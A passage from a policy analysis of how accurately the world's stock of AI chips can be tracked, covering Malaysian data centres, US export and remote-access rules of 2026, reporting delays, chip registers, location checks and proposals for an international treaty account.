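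Electricity capacity gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips. The same article puts Malaysia's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, when the company reported 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. At that ratio, about 920,000 H100e per gigawatt, the high case would need about 0.8 gigawatts, more than half of what Malaysia had almost a year later.

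This seems a lot for a country that also hosts cloud services for social media and online shops, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) points out, so the true figure is probably well below the high case. But power is only a rough check, because the number of H100e per gigawatt changes as chips improve. Epoch's figures for OpenAI give only about 515,000 at the end of 2023.

### What could hide in the error

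In a world stock of 20 million H100e, a 2% error is 400,000 H100e, equivalent to about 160,000 B200s, or 2,200 racks of 72. Epoch AI estimates that all the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2024 came to slightly less than that (386,000 H100e).

An owner who put all these chips in one place would need more than 400 megawatts, and satellite images would probably show the building and its power lines. If the owner spread the same chips over 40 sites of 11 megawatts each, the sites would look much like ordinary data centres. Dispersed chips are less convenient for training one very large model, but they can still run finished models or train smaller ones.

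Current records fall far short of 2% accuracy. The range for Malaysia alone spans about 520,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling into China is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, or 1.4% to 8% of the world stock. Random errors in different countries' figures would partly cancel out in a total, but a consistent mistake, such as a wrong price for B200s, wouldn't.

How accurate an account needs to be depends on what governments want it for. An error of 10% or even 20% might be tolerable if they only wanted to know whether one country had twice as much computing power as another. To rule out a secret cluster of a few hundred thousand H100e, they would have to track individual machines.

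### How quickly the figures go out of date

If the computing power sold grows steadily at 2.5 times a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates, the share of all computing power ever sold that is missing from records t years old is:

missing share = 1 − 2.5^(−t)

For six months, t is 0.5 and the missing share is 37%. The table applies the formula to several kinds of record, using typical delays.

| Record | Delay | Share missing |
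|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports to a regulator | Up to 1 month | Up to 7% |
| Monthly customs statistics | About 2 months | 14% |
| Half-yearly figures | 6 months | 37% |
| Annual reports due the following September, as for ozone-depleting substances | 9 months | 50% |
| A typical American indictment | 18 months | 75% |

Even an eight-day delay would leave out 2%. The annual declarations that work well enough for chemicals would therefore be nearly useless for AI chips.

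Analysts can partly make up for a delay by assuming that recent trends have continued. This works when imports are steady, but Malaysia's more than quadrupled between one March and the next. Supply can also stop suddenly. In November 2026, Nvidia told server makers to halt shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A forecast based on that autumn's trade would overstate what arrived there afterwards.

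### The US rule of November 2026

The new American licensing rule will produce better records than customs statistics for some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these countries, buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from the licence only if the exporter reports the shipments by the first business day of the following month.

According to the National Law Review (2026), each report identifies the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. This removes the need to guess models and prices. For instance, a shipment of 1,000 chips rated at 36,000 TPP each has 36 million TPP, or about 2,270 H100e at 15,832 TPP per H100.

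The reports don't have to include serial numbers, though, so officials can't use them to tell whether a server later found in Shanghai is one of those listed. They go to the US government, so other countries would have to trust its totals. For buyers who aren't exempt, the licence shows what the government approved, which may be more than the seller delivers.

The rule's other main part concerns remote use. Anyone who knows that chips are going to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is small. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s would exceed it.

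The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, including ones that share work over a network, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting its chips between buildings. The rule also covers indirect access, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a user inside them. A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies only after its chips arrive needs permission at that point.

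Sellers have to collect information on how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the government presumes the seller knew of the restricted use. This could create the first systematic records of who rents AI chips abroad, but most would stay in companies' files until an official asked for them.

Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they all applied, their applications would amount to a one-off inventory of the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. It seems unlikely that they all will. One cloud executive quoted by CNA said nobody knew how to apply, and some operators may prefer to end the contracts.

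The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. It appears to extend export controls to a service, and WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had asked Congress for a law giving it that power. If a court found that BIS lacks the power without such a law, the flow of information on remote use could stop.

BIS claims that an older rule already covered cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies in breach of that rule to come forward voluntarily. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49%. Firms near the 50% threshold may have detailed records of their Chinese customers but be reluctant to volunteer them, since the records could show a breach.

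A government can demand much more of each shipment, as a separate American rule shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, including a laboratory check of every shipment before it leaves the United States. It also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers, so the bureau needs a running count of both to apply the limit.

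### Malaysia's planned disclosures

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know where the centres are and which operators and large cloud companies are behind them. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them.

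A count of GPUs would be much better than a dollar value, but it would still be incomplete without the chip models, since 10,000 B200s have the computing power of 25,000 H100s. The disclosures will cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so Huawei's chips would presumably be left out. A data centre bill isn't due in parliament until 2027.

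Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that a site's power use can't show how many chips it holds. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but neither always draws its rated power, and cooling and other equipment use an unknown amount more. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

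Power data would be more useful for catching large discrepancies. If a company declared 20,000 B200s at one site, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts at full load. If the site used only 5 megawatts month after month, most of the chips would have to be idle, in storage or somewhere else, and an inspector would have good reason to visit.

Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. This would make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover for re-exports, and should make figures for planned capacity more realistic. Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have begun operating. Johari put the maximum demand of all 117 at about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity that industry sources estimate.

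For now, Malaysia's government has little information about chips that have left the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari first said he couldn't see what law would apply if Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own data centres. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that his ministry then announced it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any. Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025, so permit files don't cover earlier exports.

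### Notifications, registers and location checks

A government could also require sellers to report every transfer of AI chips, including resales, without making them wait for permission. An appendix to CNAS's 2025 paper on smuggling contains draft wording for such a requirement in American export rules. These notifications would supply the import and export figures for the account with almost no delay. But a smuggler would not file one, so someone still has to check whether the chips are where they were last reported to be.

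A register makes that check possible by recording the serial number and current holder of each machine. One serial number was enough to trace the rack in Shanghai to a buyer in Malaysia. But a server's serial number doesn't help trace its chips once someone has removed them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes a digital or physical identity for each advanced chip, with manufacturers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers to a common registry.

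Location checks would let an official confirm a register entry without travelling. In one version, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds.

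A slow reply proves much less, because network traffic could have delayed it. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply, and a thief who copied a chip's key could reply from anywhere. Many existing chips also lack the necessary features. For that reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges governments to start tracking existing chips closely, including resales of H100s, before any agreement exists.

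### Country ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States already published limits on computing power by country in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the default ceiling for most countries was 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100e. A country that made satisfactory security commitments to the US government could receive up to twice as much.

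Customs statistics would have been a poor way to enforce such a ceiling. The computer systems that Taiwan exported to Malaysia in March 2025 held somewhere between 36,000 and 103,000 H100e. That one month's trade could have used up less than three-quarters of the default ceiling or more than twice the whole of it. (Some of the servers might not have counted, because the rule had separate arrangements for approved companies.)

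Those arrangements also required an account of stocks. Companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). To check this, BIS would have needed to know where each company kept all its controlled chips. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient (about 1,700 H100e) didn't need a licence, so BIS would have needed records other than licences to detect someone placing many small orders through shell companies.

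Nobody learned how well any of this would work, because the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced," according to the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded it (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

### Proposals for an international account

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements mostly start by asking whether anyone is training a forbidden AI model. They need an account of chips because inspecting declared data centres cannot detect training at an undeclared one. Yonadav Shavit made this argument in 2023 in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He proposed having chips record evidence of the training they do, and monitoring the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

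*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data, along with satellite images and financial intelligence, among the methods a government can use with little or no access to the suspected country. This is a realistic use of the data, and close to how nuclear inspectors already use trade statistics.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with a draft treaty that covers every term in the stock equation. Monitoring at chip factories would track new chips from manufacture onwards, supplying the production figures. Within 120 days, each country would move its larger groups of chips into declared sites and give an international body a register of them, which would provide the opening stock. Countries would give at least 14 days' notice of any domestic or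 international transfer, and the sending and receiving countries would arrange the route and custody of international shipments with that body. Nobody could destroy chips without supervision, so the retirement figures would be reliable too.

The draft cites arms control treaties as precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, countries gave each other inventories of their largest warships and notice of replacements. But a battleship is hard to hide and takes years to build, while the stock of AI chips changes quickly. If computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, about a quarter of the computing power in place at the end of the draft's 120-day period would have been added during that period. Notices of transfers would therefore have to start on the first day.

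*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to confirm where they are and who owns them. Sampling can detect missing chips with few visits. If 2% of the chips on a register were missing, inspectors who picked 149 at random would have a 95% chance of choosing at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98^149). They would then have to work out whether someone had diverted the chip or the owner had made a mistake.

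But sampling can't reveal chips that were never on the register. Trade and production records can help, because they don't come from the people who compile the register. If Nvidia's accounts and other countries' exports implied that a country had 1.5 million H100e and its register listed 1 million, inspectors could ask about the difference. A difference of 50,000 would be smaller than the errors in the trade figures, so inspectors couldn't confidently question it.

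### Falsified and withheld data

Countries publish trade statistics mainly for economic reasons. Once the figures can lead to penalties, governments will have more reason to change or withhold them. The risk of penalties already exists to some extent, since the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions. A government that expected such a penalty might merge the customs codes for computers into a broader category or stop publishing them.

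The whole account would be harder to falsify than any single record in it. A country that wanted to hide imports would also need the exporting country to understate its exports, or a smuggler to hide the shipment from the exporting country. A few companies make nearly all the chips, and their output has to appear somewhere in the account. A country could more easily admit that the chips had arrived and then falsely claim that they had broken or been scrapped, which is why supervised destruction matters.

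Companies could still deceive governments that report honestly. According to American prosecutors, Supermicro's auditors checked but didn't detect the alleged diversion to China. A random check of serial numbers would be harder to prepare for than an announced visit, but only if the inspectors could verify that the numbers belonged to the chips inside.

China's chips are especially hard to account for because outsiders know less about its data centres than about American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower limits because they include only verified systems. A treaty that relied on outside estimates for China and detailed registers for everyone else would be hard to defend as fair, so China would have to declare its own stock of chips and accept some inspections.

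### Commercial secrecy

Cloud companies don't want competitors to know where their chips are or who rents them. Most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers, an analyst told The Straits Times. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The ministry had no details of the operators' Chinese customers when it announced its plans.

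This is a good reason to keep the register private rather than do without one. Chemical companies already report trade to their governments, which pass on national totals. A chip register could work the same way, with owners reporting serial numbers to a national authority and the international body seeing only totals and the entries it picks for inspection. To stop anyone from altering the list afterwards, the authority could first publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if any entry did.

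Military data centres would be harder to include. A government could declare how many chips these sites hold without letting anyone in, but inspectors would then have to accept the figure unchecked. If the sites held more than a few percent of a country's chips, the unchecked share would be larger than the 2% error considered above.

### Taiwan's status

Nearly all AI chips start in Taiwan, which can't join a United Nations treaty. China would object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as a state, but an international account without Taiwan would have no direct record of most production.

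The IAEA has worked around a similar problem in Taiwan, which isn't a member, by inspecting nuclear material there under an agreement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories. Alternatively, TSMC and the chip designers could report as companies, without Taiwan's government taking part. Other countries' import records would help check the reports in either case.

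### Chips that a country makes itself

Trade statistics miss chips that China makes for itself. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of new computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's legal sales there had paused at the time, so licensed H200 sales could put Nvidia back in the lead.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by up to 490,000 H100e, more than 2% of the world stock. Once Huawei no longer depends on imported dies and memory, an international account would need records from inside Chinese factories. Inspectors could count the wafers that enter a factory and the finished chips that leave it, much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, but Huawei and its suppliers would have to let them in.

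### Chips used from another country

Even a completely accurate account of where chips are can mislead governments about who benefits from them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own data, because many of the systems it lists are available over the cloud. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, that half could support up to about 640,000 H100e, although much of it surely runs ordinary computing.

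Estimates of how much AI computing capacity China uses abroad are rough. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites unnamed research that puts data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere at about 24% of China's AI computing capacity. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 36%. The two estimates may use different definitions of capacity, and neither is based on a count of customers.

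Governments could keep a second account, in the same units, of how much computing power companies from each country rent. The new American rule could provide some of the data, but it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. The figures would also change faster than chips can move, because a customer can end a contract in one country and start another elsewhere within days. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The data centre's owner, YTL Power, denies that its sites helped transfer chips to Chinese customers and says it provides only space, power, cooling and connectivity. Customs records could show whether the chips stayed in Johor, but investigators would need Speedmatrix's contracts or computer logs to find out whether Alibaba used the chips.
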